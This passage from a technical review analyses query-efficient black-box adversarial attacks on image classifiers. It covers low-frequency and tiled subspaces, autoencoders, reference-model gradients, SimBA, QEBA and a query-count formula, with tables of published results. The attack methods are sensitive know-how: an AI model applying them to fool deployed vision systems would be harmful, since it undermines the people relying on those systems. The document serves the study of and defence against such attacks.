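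### Low-frequency cosine components

The discrete cosine transform writes each colour channel of an image as a sum of cosine waves. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) restricts the perturbation to the lowest fraction r of the frequencies along each axis. This leaves k = r²d dimensions to search, or 2,352 out of 150,528 for r = 1/8.

To find out how the restriction affects the C&W attack, they gave the attack full access to a ResNet-50 and confined it to these subspaces. The last two columns of the table below follow from their mean squared errors and the √(d/k) formula.

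| k | Success rate | Mean squared error | Length relative to unrestricted attack | Same, for a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,528 | 100% | 2.78 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 1 |
| 2,352 | 100% | 6.94 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 | 8 |
| 588 | 95.5% | 1.61 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 | 16 |
| 147 | 56.0% | 1.56 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 | 32 |

The relative length is 1/√s to first order, so a value of 1.6 means that a subspace with 1.6% of the dimensions captures a share s of about 0.4. This estimate is rough because it uses averages over images and treats the network as linear, but the subspace clearly captures much more than a random one of the same size would. The lengths for 588 and 147 dimensions probably cover only the images on which the attack succeeded, which would make them too low.

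A captured share of 0.4 is compatible with either a high or a low effective rank. The effective rank would be about 14,000 if 40% of the gradients' squared length were spread evenly over the subspace's 2,352 dimensions and the other 60% evenly over the remaining dimensions. It would be 1 if all the gradients were the same vector, with 40% of its squared length in the subspace.

Guo, Frank and Weinberger then applied the restriction to two black-box attacks. The boundary attack, which uses only the network's predicted label, starts from a misclassified noise image and moves towards the original image in random steps, keeping only positions that the network still misclassifies. With low-frequency steps, the median number of queries fell from 4,020 to 1,128. Part of this reduction comes from fixing the size of the noise steps, which lets the modified attack make one query per iteration instead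 of two.

The other test, which is easier to interpret, used NES (natural evolution strategies), a score-based attack that estimates gradients from random probes, to make the network predict a chosen class. With r = 1/2, which keeps a quarter of the dimensions, the median number of queries fell from 22,389 to 12,444.

Smoothness matters more than the number of dimensions. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, varied which frequencies a perturbation could contain and attacked the leading defences from a 2017 competition. The attacks improved only when the perturbation could include low frequencies. However, people could see the low-frequency perturbations at the competition's ℓ∞ budget of 16/255.

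### Tiles and the previous gradient

A simpler way to keep a perturbation smooth is to divide the image into square tiles and change all pixels in a tile by the same amount. Ilyas and colleagues used tiles of 6 by 6 pixels on Inception v3, which reduces the search from 268,203 dimensions to about 7,500.

Averaging a gradient over each tile is the same as projecting it onto this subspace, so the cosine between the averaged and original gradients equals √s. If the derivatives of neighbouring pixels were unrelated, the cosine would be about 1/6 for tiles 6 pixels wide. Ilyas and colleagues measured the cosine on 5,000 ImageNet images and found it stayed "relatively high" even for large tiles, but they give the values only as a curve.

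They also measured how much the gradient changes during an attack. Along the path of an NES attack, gradients at successive steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, averaged over 1,000 images. The gradients remained correlated even for steps of length 4, a typical ℓ2 budget for the whole perturbation. These gradients come from slightly altered versions of the same image, so they would be similar even if the gradients at different images were perpendicular.

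Their attack uses this similarity by keeping a running estimate v of the gradient. At each step, it compares the loss along v + δu and v − δu for one random u, moves v towards the better of the two, and then moves the image along v. Each step takes two queries, because the attack corrects the old estimate instead of computing a new one. In the tiled version, v and u have one entry per tile and colour channel.

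On images where plain NES succeeded, reusing the gradient reduced the average number of queries under an ℓ∞ budget from 1,735 to 1,214, and adding tiles reduced it to 703. Under an ℓ2 budget, the average fell from 2,938 to 2,421 and then to 999, so tiles accounted for most of the reduction there.

They also expressed 5,000 gradients in terms of pixels, wavelets (localised waves of different sizes) and principal components, and computed the share of each gradient's squared length in its k largest coefficients. The gradients weren't significantly sparse in any of the three. The test chose the k largest coefficients separately for each image, so a fixed set of k directions can capture no more of a gradient's squared length. Restricting the search to a small fixed set of these directions would therefore leave out much of the gradient.

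### Upsampling, grouping and principal components

*AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) searches for a small picture and enlarges it to the size of the image to make the perturbation. One version enlarges it by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values, so the possible perturbations form a k-dimensional subspace. The other uses the second half of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct unlabelled images. This enlargement isn't linear, so the possible perturbations form a curved surface with at most k dimensions.

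In the paper's experiments, AutoZOOM took at least 93% fewer queries than ZOO, an older attack that estimates derivatives one coordinate at a time. Most of the saving comes from probing one random direction per step instead of 128 coordinates. The figure doesn't measure the benefit of a smaller search space, because both attacks searched spaces of the same reduced dimension.

Tu and colleagues also compared their own attack with and without the autoencoder. Reducing the dimension cut the number of queries by 35–40% on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet they put the reduction at 95% or more, since the unrestricted attack did not succeed within 200,000 queries. But the faster attack produced relatively large perturbations. According to Guo, Frank and Weinberger, low-frequency NES took a similar number of queries on ImageNet (17,558 on average, compared with 13,525 for Tu and colleagues' attack)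 and produced perturbations about a quarter as long.

In *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2017) also wanted to make the number of queries independent of the image size. The conference version, *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, describes their two methods. Random feature grouping divides the pixels at random into groups and measures one slope per group. The method based on principal component analysis measures slopes only along the leading principal components of the data.

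Random groups of pixels should capture no more of the gradient than a random subspace of the same dimension. With m pixels per group, there are k = d/m directions. If the derivatives within a group have unrelated signs, they mostly cancel, and the groups capture about 1/m = k/d of the gradient's squared length. Grouping therefore reduces the number of queries and the captured squared length by about the same factor. Tiles are also groups, but their neighbouring pixels have similar derivatives, so less cancels.

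### The span of unlabelled images

*Spanning attack* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) builds the subspace from 1,000 unlabelled ImageNet images. It computes an orthonormal basis for their span and draws the random probes of existing attacks from that span. This reduced the median number of queries for the score-based random gradient-free (RGF) attack on a ResNet-50 from 358 to 205.

Their motivation comes from simpler classifiers. The weight vector of a linear support vector machine is a combination of training inputs, so the smallest adversarial perturbation is too. They prove the same for nearest-neighbour classifiers but leave open when it holds for neural networks. Even where the property does hold, as in the fully connected networks with weight decay described earlier, it wouldn't explain why 1,000 images are enough.

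In one control, Wang and colleagues replaced the photographs with 1,000 images of uniform random noise. The median number of queries stayed at 358 and the mean rose from 590 to 654, which agrees with the calculation that a random subspace has a factor of 1. In another control, photographs from Flickr8k worked as well as ImageNet images, with a mean of 318 queries compared with 330, so the subspace seems to capture something about photographs in general.

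The attack needed fewer queries without the directions in which photographs vary most. Wang and colleagues ranked the 1,000 directions by singular value and repeated the attack with 800 of them. The mean number of queries fell to 299 without the top 200 and rose to 354 without the bottom 200. The top components of photographs are mostly very smooth patterns, so this is consistent with the low success rate of the C&W attack in the 147 lowest-frequency dimensions. Moderately smooth patterns seem to be better directions of attack than the smoothest ones.

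### Pixel and cosine directions in SimBA

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, compare pixel and cosine directions within one very simple attack, called SimBA. It works as follows:

1. Pick a direction at random from a fixed set of perpendicular unit vectors, without replacement.
2. Add 0.2 times this vector to the image, and keep the change if the probability of the correct class falls.
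3. Otherwise subtract the same amount, and keep that change if the probability falls.
4. If neither works, discard the direction and return to step 1.

The perturbation has length 0.2√T after T accepted steps, whichever set of directions the attacker uses. The pixel version changes one colour value at a time. The cosine version starts with the lowest eighth of the frequencies and adds higher ones if it uses those up.

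On a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, the pixel version took an average of 1,665 queries and the cosine version 1,283 (the paper's text gives 1,232). The medians were 944 and 582. The number of queries differs from the number of altered coordinates because testing a direction takes one or two queries and may leave the image unchanged. The cosine version's perturbations were also shorter, with an average length of 3.06 compared with 3.98. In a test on one image, 98% of the cosine directions lowered the probability when added or subtracted, compared with 73% of the pixel directions.

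The advantage disappeared on CIFAR-10, where the median was 297 queries for pixels and 312 for cosines. Guo, Gardner and colleagues attribute this to the smaller images. A CIFAR-10 pixel covers as much of the scene as a 7-by-7-pixel tile on ImageNet, so CIFAR-10 images have less fine detail to exclude.

In *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022), Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto ran SimBA on ImageNet with other sets of directions. Principal components of the images did better than pixels but worse than cosines. Directions computed from model gradients, which *QEBA* (2020) also uses, did about as well as cosines.

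### Queries with and without each restriction

The table below gives the unrestricted attack's result before each arrow and the restricted attack's result after it. For SimBA, the first result is for pixels and the second is for cosines. In the tile comparison, both attacks reuse the previous gradient. All ℓ2 lengths are for pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Source and attack | Data and network | k out of d | Budget; query limit | Queries | Success rate |
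|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo, Frank and Weinberger, boundary attack | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 147 to 9,408 out of 150,528, chosen per image | ℓ2, 12.27; 30,000 | median 4,020 → 1,128 | not stated |
| Guo, Frank and Weinberger, NES, chosen class | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | a quarter of d | ℓ∞, 0.03; 100,000 | median 22,389 → 12,444 | 94.7% → 98.6% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, tiles | ImageNet, Inception v3 | about 7,500 out of 268,203 | ℓ∞; 10,000 | mean 1,781 → 1,117 | 88.4% → 95.4% |
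| Ilyas and colleagues, tiles | ImageNet, Inception v3 | about 7,500 out of 268,203 | ℓ2; 10,000 | mean 2,690 → 1,858 | 69.6% → 84.5% |
| Tu and colleagues, autoencoder, chosen class | MNIST, convolutional network | 196 out of 784 | no fixed budget | mean 510 after a 35–40% saving | 100% with restriction |
| Tu and colleagues, autoencoder, chosen class | CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 192 out of 3,072 | no fixed budget | mean 259 after a 35–40% saving | 100% with restriction |
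| Tu and colleagues, autoencoder, chosen class | ImageNet, Inception v3 | 3,072 out of 268,203 | no fixed budget; 200,000 | over 200,000 → mean 13,525 | 100% with restriction |
| Wang and colleagues, RGF | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1,000 out of 150,528 | ℓ2, 12.27; 10,000 | median 358 → 205 | 97.1% → 99.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, RGF | ImageNet, VGG-16 | 1,000 out of 150,528 | ℓ2, 12.27; 10,000 | median 256 → 154 | 96.6% → 97.5% |
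| Wang and colleagues, RGF | ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 1,000 out of 150,528 | ℓ2, 12.27; 10,000 | median 358 → 154 | 98.1% → 99.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, Sign-OPT (label-only) | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1,000 out of 150,528 | ℓ2, 12.27; 10,000 | median 2,143 → 647 | 97% → 100% |
| Guo, Gardner and colleagues, SimBA | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | lowest eighth of frequencies, then more | no fixed budget; 10,000 steps | median 944 → 582 | 98.6% → 97.8% |
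| Guo, Gardner and colleagues, SimBA, chosen class | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | lowest eighth of frequencies, then more | no fixed budget; 30,000 steps | median 7,038 → 4,854 | 100% → 96.5% |

Comparing different rows can be misleading, because attacks that aim for a chosen class are harder and the budgets differ. The number of queries also doesn't vary in step with k. Searching in the same span of 1,000 photographs saved a smaller proportion of queries with RGF than with Sign-OPT on the same network.

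### Images with gradients outside the subspace

The captured share s varies between images, and an average can hide images with very little of their gradient in the subspace. If the perturbation length needed in the subspace, about r*/√s, exceeds the budget, the attack can't succeed however many queries it makes. Even when the budget is large enough, restricting the search to the subspace slows it down if s is less than k/d.

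With a large budget, few images are impossible to attack within the subspace. CaffeNet's typical boundary distance of 52 is about 0.2 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. A budget of 12.27 then requires a captured share of only 0.03%, and a random subspace of 1,000 dimensions has 0.7%. This explains how the attack of Wang and colleagues could succeed on 96% of images in the span of random noise. With a budget of 1, the required share would be 4%, so the same random subspace would fail on a typical image.

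In most rows of the table, the success rate is higher when the search is restricted. The unrestricted attacks probably failed on many images because they ran out of queries, not because no perturbation existed, and a faster search succeeds on some of those images. With SimBA, the restriction lowers the success rate because the query limits are high enough for the pixel version to finish. When the attack had to reach a chosen class, the pixel version succeeded on every image, but the cosine version still failed on about 3% after as many as 60,000 queries.

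The C&W attack failed on 44% of images in 147 dimensions even though it had the exact gradient, so a shortage of queries can't explain the failures. The small share of the gradient that the subspace captures explains them only partly, because if the boundary were flat, a long enough perturbation in the subspace would still succeed. Curved boundaries, the limits on pixel values or an imperfect search must also have contributed.

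A restriction that suits one network may not suit another. Ilyas and colleagues chose their settings on Inception v3 and reused them on VGG-16. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attack with tiles and gradient reuse failed on 17.2% of images on VGG-16, compared with 11.6% for plain NES. On the images that NES fooled, the two attacks took almost the same number of queries, 1,219 and 1,244. Tile size may not be the only cause, because the step sizes were also chosen on Inception v3.

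Attackers can reduce the risk by choosing the subspace separately for each image. Guo, Frank and Weinberger found that the boundary attack progressed faster at first with more frequencies but later stalled, and that it eventually reached smaller perturbations with fewer. They therefore started several runs with values of r between 1/32 and 1/4 and repeatedly dropped the least successful half.

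## Searching in subspaces taken from other models' gradients

Search directions taken from smooth patterns or photographs don't depend on the model under attack. An attacker who has a reference model for a similar task can instead use its gradients to choose directions. The attacker can compute the reference gradient at the image being altered, or collect reference gradients at many other images in advance and search the subspace they span. The first method has brought the median number of queries below ten on some ImageNet networks. In a direct comparison, a linear subspace built by the second method did no better than smooth patterns. Most of the reduction in queries therefore seems to come from networks having similar gradients at the same image, which doesn't require the gradients at different images to share directions.

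### Transfer at one image and subspaces shared by all

Two extreme cases show how different these explanations are. Suppose the reference model is an exact copy of the target. Its gradient equals the target's at every image, so the attacker needs no queries to estimate the target's gradient, even if the gradients at different images are all perpendicular. Now suppose the gradients of both models always lie in the same 50 dimensions, but at any given image the two gradients point in unrelated directions within them. The reference gradient at the current image would be of little use, but 50 directions collected from other images would let the attacker measure the target's gradient with 51 queries.

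A direct test would run the same attack with reference gradients taken at images other than the one being attacked. If the attack still saved queries, the models would share a subspace, and if it did not, the gradients would transfer only image by image. None of the papers below includes this test, but some include similar ablations.

At a single image, a reference model's gradient can save many queries even when it is far from parallel to the true gradient. By the earlier formula, q random probes give an estimate whose squared cosine with the true gradient averages q/d. A reference gradient with a cosine of 0.1 is therefore as good as an estimate from 1,505 probes on ImageNet or 31 on CIFAR-10.

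### The Subspace Attack

Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019), in *Subspace Attack*, modified the score-based attack of Ilyas and colleagues, which keeps a running estimate v of the gradient and corrects it at every step. They replaced its random probes with reference gradients:

1. Pick one of the reference models at random and compute its loss gradient u at the current image.
2. Query the target at two nearby points, one along v + τu and one along v − τu, where τ is a small constant.
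3. Add a multiple of u to v, in proportion to the difference between the two losses.
4. Move every pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction of v's sign, and keep the total change within the budget.

In step 1, the attack also switches off some of the reference model's units at random (dropout), so that one model supplies many slightly different gradients. The dropout rate starts at 5% and rises to 50% during the attack.

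Yan and colleagues deliberately used weak reference models. For CIFAR-10, they trained an AlexNet and four VGG networks on 2,000 images that the target had not seen. For ImageNet, they trained three ResNets on 75,000 images. They attacked 1,000 images from each dataset, with a limit of 10,000 queries and ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet. In the table, results for the attack of Ilyas and colleagues are before each arrow, and results for the Subspace Attack are after it. The query counts include only successful attacks.

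| Target network | Mean queries | Median queries | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 713 → 392 | 266 → 60 | 1.2% → 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10, GDAS | 373 → 250 | 128 → 58 | 0% → 0% |
| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet | 1,160 → 555 | 610 → 184 | 1.2% → 0.7% |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 887 → 462 | 222 → 96 | 4.2% → 1.1% |
| ImageNet, PNAS-Net | 1,437 → 680 | 552 → 160 | 12.1% → 4.2% |
| ImageNet, SENet | 1,055 → 456 | 300 → 66 | 6.4% → 1.9% |

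The abstract describes this as a reduction of up to two times in the mean number of queries and up to four times in the median. On ImageNet, the older attack already searched a 7,500-dimensional space of tiles, so the savings from the reference gradients came on top of those from smoothness. The gain was smaller when the attack had to reach a chosen class. In that setting, the mean on the wide ResNet fell only from 5,003 to 4,360 queries, although the median fell from 1,510 to 690.

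The number of reference models made little difference. Against the wide ResNet, the attack took an average of 400 queries with one reference model, 395 with three and 392 with five. Computing all five gradients at every step and searching their whole span took 389. The quality of the reference models mattered much more. Without dropout, the average fell from 519 queries to 239 when Yan and colleagues trained the reference models on 10,000 images instead of 2,000, and to 59 when they used the target's own 50,000 training images.

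In this last case, the attack needed a median of 12 queries. It uses at least two queries per step, so it typically took at most six steps of 1/255 and succeeded before it could use up its budget of 8/255. It can't have used the queries for much more than checking that the reference gradient pointed the right way. This looks like transfer at the current image, since the attack recomputes its directions at every step and needs only one reference gradient at a time.

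Dropout mainly helped with the images for which that gradient was a poor guide. With the weakest reference models, it reduced the failure rate from 9.6% to 0.3%. Adding random vectors to the search directions did not help much.

Yan and colleagues motivated the attack with a different experiment, in which they confined the older attack to random subspaces of CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional input space. Increasing the subspace's dimension beyond 500 hardly changed the failure rate or the number of queries, and they took this as evidence that the problem has a lower dimension than it seems. But as explained earlier, success in random subspaces is not evidence that the gradients have anything in common. Their comparison of reference gradients with random directions is more relevant. The span of up to nine reference gradients at the same image captured more of the target's gradient than the span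 of an equal number of random directions.

### When one reference gradient is enough

Lord and colleagues designed a transfer attack that takes all its search directions from reference models. At each step, it tries a reference model's normalised loss gradient, first forwards and then backwards, and keeps the step if the target's loss rises. If this fails for every reference model, it tries random combinations of a reference model's class-score gradients at the same image until one raises the target's loss, then returns to the loss gradient. These combinations lie in the row space of the reference model's Jacobian.

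They tested the attack on 2,000 ImageNet images per network, with an ℓ2 budget of 12.27 for images of 224 by 224 pixels and a limit of 10,000 queries. The single reference model was a ResNet-152. The set of four was a VGG-19, a ResNet-34, a DenseNet-121 and a MobileNet-v2.

| Target network | Success, loss gradient only, one reference | Success, loss gradient only, four references | Full attack, one reference |
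|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 58.6% | 98.7% | 99.9%, median 6 queries |
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 96.5% | 99.9%, median 4 queries |
| Inception v3 | 38.3% | 80.2% | 98.6%, median 18 queries |

The loss gradient is a single direction at each step, so its success rates measure only transfer at the current image. These rates were highest when a reference model belonged to the same family as the target. For instance, the success rate on VGG-16 rose by 40 percentage points with the set that included VGG-19, and Inception v3, which had no close relative in either set, was the hardest target. Similar gradients at the same image would explain this pattern if related networks have them. A subspace common to all networks trained on photographs would not by itself explain why the model family matters.

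*Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019) had already combined a reference gradient with random probes. In tests by Lord and colleagues, this attack took a median of 62 to 282 queries with one reference model, and 16 to 90 after they changed its step size and number of probes. Part of the difference between published attacks therefore comes from their settings.

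The ℓ2 budget also makes transfer easy, because at CaffeNet's typical boundary distance a perturbation this long needs a cosine of only 0.016 with the boundary normal to reach the boundary. Yan and colleagues cite earlier work that found the gradients of different networks to be nearly perpendicular, but transfer can still be easy because a cosine near zero can be many times the 0.0026 typical of a random direction.

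Label-only attacks can use the same information, but they need a way to set how much weight it gets. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts from Sign-OPT, an attack that looks for the direction in which the boundary is closest. A single query shows whether a small turn of this direction brings the boundary closer, but not by how much. Sign-OPT therefore adds up random vectors with equal weights, each with a plus or minus sign.

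Suppose that one of the q vectors is a reference gradient with a cosine of α to the true one, and the rest are random. Ma and colleagues prove that the estimate then has an expected cosine of about

[α + (q − 1) √(1 − α²) √(2/(πd))] / √q.

With equal weights, the cosine for ImageNet with q = 100 and α = 0.1 is 0.030, compared with 0.021 for random vectors alone. The reference gradient alone would give 0.1, so equal weights lose most of its benefit. The better method, Prior-OPT, uses some extra queries to measure the slope along the reference gradient and weights it accordingly. With accurate weights, the cosine would be slightly above 0.1, and the 99 random vectors would contribute almost nothing.

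They report that their attacks needed fewer queries than 11 earlier attacks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and that using several reference models improved the results further. Like the Subspace Attack, these attacks recompute the reference gradient for every image, so their success is not evidence that different images share a subspace.

### QEBA's three subspaces

Using a fixed subspace tests the other explanation, because the attacker chooses it before seeing the image. *QEBA* uses one with HopSkipJump, a label-only attack that makes a network assign a chosen class. HopSkipJump starts from an image of that class. It then repeatedly estimates the gradient at the decision boundary from the labels of randomly perturbed images, moves along the estimate, and moves back towards the image being attacked until it reaches the boundary again.

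*QEBA* draws the random perturbations from one of three subspaces, each with 9,408 of the 150,528 dimensions. One contains small pictures enlarged by bilinear interpolation, and another contains the lowest quarter of the frequencies along each axis. The third is spanned by the leading principal components of reference gradients, which the researchers obtained by averaging the gradients of five ImageNet networks at each of a reported 280,000 images.

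The target was a ResNet-18. The table shows the share of 50 ImageNet image pairs for which each version brought the perturbation below lengths of 12.3 and 3.9, which correspond to the paper's mean squared errors of 0.001 and 0.0001.

| Length reached | Queries | HopSkipJump | Bilinear | Low-frequency | Reference gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.3 | 5,000 | 16% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| 12.3 | 10,000 | 50% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
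| 12.3 | 20,000 | 84% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| 3.9 | 5,000 | 2% | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| 3.9 | 10,000 | 6% | 32% | 30% | 20% |
| 3.9 | 20,000 | 28% | 70% | 66% | 68% |

All three subspaces helped, but the one from reference gradients did no better than the two that can be built without a model. With 50 pairs, most of the differences between the three are only one to three images. The reference gradients did no better on a face-recognition network either. The simplest explanation is that the leading components of the gradients are mostly smooth patterns too, so the three subspaces overlap.

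*QEBA* suggests instead that 280,000 images were too few to find good components in 150,528 dimensions. That may be true of the thousandth or five-thousandth component. But if the gradients shared only a few dozen strong directions, far fewer images should be enough to find them. Kamath and colleagues got as good a leading direction from 64 images as from 1,024.

The paper also proves a label-only version of the earlier formula for probing within a subspace. With B perpendicular random probes in k dimensions and a captured share of s, the expected cosine approaches

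c √(sB/k)

as the probes get shorter, where c is about 0.8 in high dimensions. (The paper writes ρ for √s.) For B = 100 in the full space, this gives 0.02. According to *QEBA*, ρ reached 0.5 with a sixteenth of the dimensions, which means a captured share of 0.25, compared with 0.06 for a random subspace. The paper puts the resulting cosine at about 0.06, but its formula gives 0.04. Doubling the cosine is worth as much as making four times as many probes.

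This is a useful saving, but much smaller than a low effective rank would allow. If the first 50 components captured a quarter of the gradient's squared length, 50 probes within them would give a cosine of about 0.4. *QEBA* weights all 9,408 components equally, so it can't benefit even if the gradient is concentrated in the first few. A run with only the first 50 or 500 components would have been a better test of low rank.

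### An autoencoder trained on gradients

Later attacks replaced the linear subspace with the output of a neural network. *Nonlinear Projection Based Gradient Estimation for Query Efficient Blackbox Attacks* gives conditions under which a linear or a nonlinear projection estimates the gradient better, and reports good results for nonlinear projections on four image datasets.

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues applied this idea to four existing attacks. They computed the gradients of a DenseNet-121 at 9,000 auxiliary images and multiplied each by an attribution map, which shows how much each part of the image contributed to the network's prediction. They then trained an autoencoder to reconstruct both the original and the weighted gradients. During an attack, they draw random vectors in the autoencoder's compressed space and decode them into image-sized perturbations, which replace the attack's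 usual random probes.

The table gives the median ℓ2 length of the perturbation for three label-only attacks, before and after this change. The attribution maps come from GradCAM, but three other methods gave almost the same lengths.

| Attack | ImageNet, vision transformer | ImageNet, EfficientNet | CUB-200 birds, ResNet-50 | Stanford Cars, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 1.63 → 1.07 | 2.05 → 1.40 | 2.64 → 0.82 | 2.94 → 2.51 |
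| Sign-OPT | 5.57 → 1.71 | 5.32 → 2.46 | 3.05 → 0.55 | 3.09 → 2.23 |
| RamBoAttack | 1.88 → 1.10 | 2.05 → 1.32 | 2.53 → 1.04 | 2.73 → 1.79 |

For the fourth attack, the score-based one by Ilyas and colleagues, the median fell from 11.18 to 2.73 on the bird images and from 10.55 to 4.00 on ImageNet. The samples were small, generally 100 images per network, although Liu and colleagues also sampled 1,000 images for the vision transformer.

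These figures measure the length of the perturbation at the end of a long run, not the number of queries to success, but they are still some evidence about search speed. The unrestricted attack could in principle find any perturbation that the decoder can produce, so if it ends with a longer one, it hasn't found the best perturbation available. In the paper's one comparison of query counts, reducing the bird network's accuracy to 66% with perturbations of length 2 took HopSkipJump about 10,000 queries without the autoencoder and fewer than 1,000 with it.

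The autoencoder is the same for every image, so transfer at the current image can't explain these gains. Useful perturbations must have something in common across many images, and it may be very general, because the auxiliary images hardly need to resemble the target's. On a bird network trained from scratch, an autoencoder trained on gradients at ImageNet images reduced the median from 1.81 to 0.58. Using pictures of cars or faces instead still reduced it to 0.79 and 0.75, respectively. Changing the reference model also mattered little. On the vision transformer, three different reference models gave medians between 1.24 and 1.43, compared with 1.63 without the autoencoder.

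Smoothness could account for much of this. The encoder halves the image's width four times, so the decoder builds its output from a grid of about 14 by 14 cells, and neighbouring pixels will tend to change together. *Progressive-Scale Boundary Blackbox Attack via Projective Gradient Estimation* finds that the efficiency of such attacks depends strongly on the scale at which they work. Liu and colleagues don't compare their method with a low-frequency subspace or an untrained decoder, so we don't know how much the reference gradients contribute.

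A linear control in the same paper is evidence against a low-dimensional subspace. When Liu and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with the top 9,024 principal components of the gradients, the attack did about as well as with no restriction. They conclude that the structure is nonlinear. But 9,000 gradients span at most 9,000 dimensions, so the "top" components included the entire span rather than a selection from it. By the earlier formula, a subspace of this size that brings no benefit captures only about 6% of the gradient's squared length, as a random one would. *QEBA* did benefit from principal components, perhaps because it used far more gradients and averaged them over five networks, which would remove some of the noise.

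Liu and colleagues attribute the large gain on birds to the lower rank they found for perturbations on that dataset. HopSkipJump gained least on a network that classifies only cars, which suggests that the bird network's narrow task is not the reason for its large gain.

The method also improved HopSkipJump against networks with defences. For a bird network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, the median fell from 2.95 to 0.88. But this network was hardly more robust than the ordinary bird network, which had a median of 2.64 under the unrestricted attack. Two adversarially trained ImageNet networks are better tests. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the autoencoder reduced their accuracy from 58% to 47% and from 76% to 59%. These effects are smaller than on most of the undefended networks, though the comparison is rough because the norms differ.

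### A latent space without reference gradients

An autoencoder can help an attacker even if nobody trains it on gradients. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, use one trained on ImageNet photographs. Their label-only attack encodes the original image x as z₀, searches for another point z in the compressed space, and submits

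x + G(z) − G(z₀),

where G is the decoder. Adding only the difference between two decoded images avoids the blur that the autoencoder would otherwise introduce.

For comparison, they ran CGBA, an attack that uses the same geometric search procedure in a low-frequency subspace of pixel space. On a vision transformer, the latent search found smaller perturbations after 1,000 queries, with an average length of 11.0 compared with 13.2 for CGBA, but larger ones after 10,000 queries, with 3.1 compared with 1.7. One would expect this from a restriction that speeds up the search but excludes the smallest perturbations. The latent search did better on ResNet-50, where it averaged 2.4 after 10,000 queries compared with 9.5 for CGBA, and in attacks that had to reach a chosen class. The same autoencoder also worked on networks trained to recognise places, with an average of 2.4 on a ResNet-50 compared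 with 7.2 for CGBA.

For a compressed space of k dimensions, Khine and colleagues argue that using differences doubles the available dimension from k to 2k. However, 2k is the upper limit for differences between any two decoded images. In an attack on one image, z₀ is fixed, so the possible perturbations still have at most k dimensions.

The latent search uses no reference gradients, so its gains must come from the structure of photographs, the shape of the decoder or the search procedure. The first two may also explain some of the success of Liu and colleagues' autoencoder. Training that autoencoder on the auxiliary photographs instead of the gradients, with the rest of the attack unchanged, would show how much the gradients add.

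## How much of the query saving low dimension explains

Black-box attacks need far fewer queries than an image has values, mainly because their perturbation budgets are many times larger than the distance to the decision boundary, so even a very inaccurate gradient estimate is enough to cross it. Searching only in promising directions saves more queries, but in comparisons on ImageNet it reduced the median number by a factor of only 2 to 12, while the large budgets account for a factor of hundreds.

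### The query formula

The calculation assumes a flat boundary, an ℓ2 budget ε and scores that the attacker can read without noise. The attacker chooses a k-dimensional subspace with captured share s of the gradient g at the image, and draws q random perpendicular unit vectors u₁, …, u_q from it. Measuring the slope along each one gives the estimate

ĝ = (g · u₁)u₁ + … + (g · u_q)u_q.

As in the earlier calculation for restricted attacks, the squared cosine between ĝ and g is about qs/k. A step of length ε along ĝ brings the image closer to the boundary by ε times the cosine, so it succeeds when the cosine is at least r*/ε:

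q ≥ (k/s)(r*/ε)².

Since q can't exceed k, this is possible only if s is at least (r*/ε)². Probing the whole input space (k = d and s = 1) takes d(r*/ε)² queries. These figures are typical values, because individual draws capture more or less than the average. The attacker also needs one query for the unaltered image.

Compared with measuring all d derivatives, the saving is a product of two factors:

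d/q = (ε/r*)² × (ds/k).

The first is the slack in the budget, which also sets the number of orthogonal adversarial directions at an image. The second is how concentrated the gradient is in the subspace, relative to a random subspace of the same dimension. The table applies the formula to ImageNet inputs, with illustrative captured shares in the last two rows.

| Search space | Captured share s | Queries, ε = 2r* | Queries, ε = 10r* |
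|---|---|---|---|
| All 150,528 dimensions | 1 | 37,632 | 1,505 |
| Random subspace, 2,352 dimensions | 0.016 | can't succeed | 1,505 |
| Smooth patterns, 2,352 dimensions | 0.25 | 2,352 | 94 |
| Shared gradient directions, 50 dimensions | 0.25 | 50 | 2 |

With a budget of ten times r*, about 1,505 queries are enough without low-rank structure. The subspace of smooth patterns reduces this to about 94. Slack contributes a factor of 100 to the total saving, and concentration contributes a factor of 16.

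### Shared directions help only an attacker who knows them

When the attacker probes at random in all dimensions, the formula depends only on d, r* and ε, and it involves the gradient at only one image. An attack on a linear classifier, whose gradients all lie on one line, therefore takes the same 1,505 queries per image as an attack on a model whose gradients at different images are all perpendicular.

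The attacker must learn the direction before benefiting from the linear classifier's structure. Measuring all the derivatives at one image takes 150,529 queries, after which every other image takes only one or two. This starts to save queries overall after about 100 images.

Random probing is hard to improve on without such knowledge. Ilyas and colleagues show that when there are fewer measured slopes than dimensions, the shortest of all the gradient estimates that fit the slopes exactly has the lowest variance. For perpendicular probes, that estimate is ĝ. They also prove that NES, the attack based on random probes, gives nearly the same estimate. They conclude that further savings have to come from prior information about the gradient.

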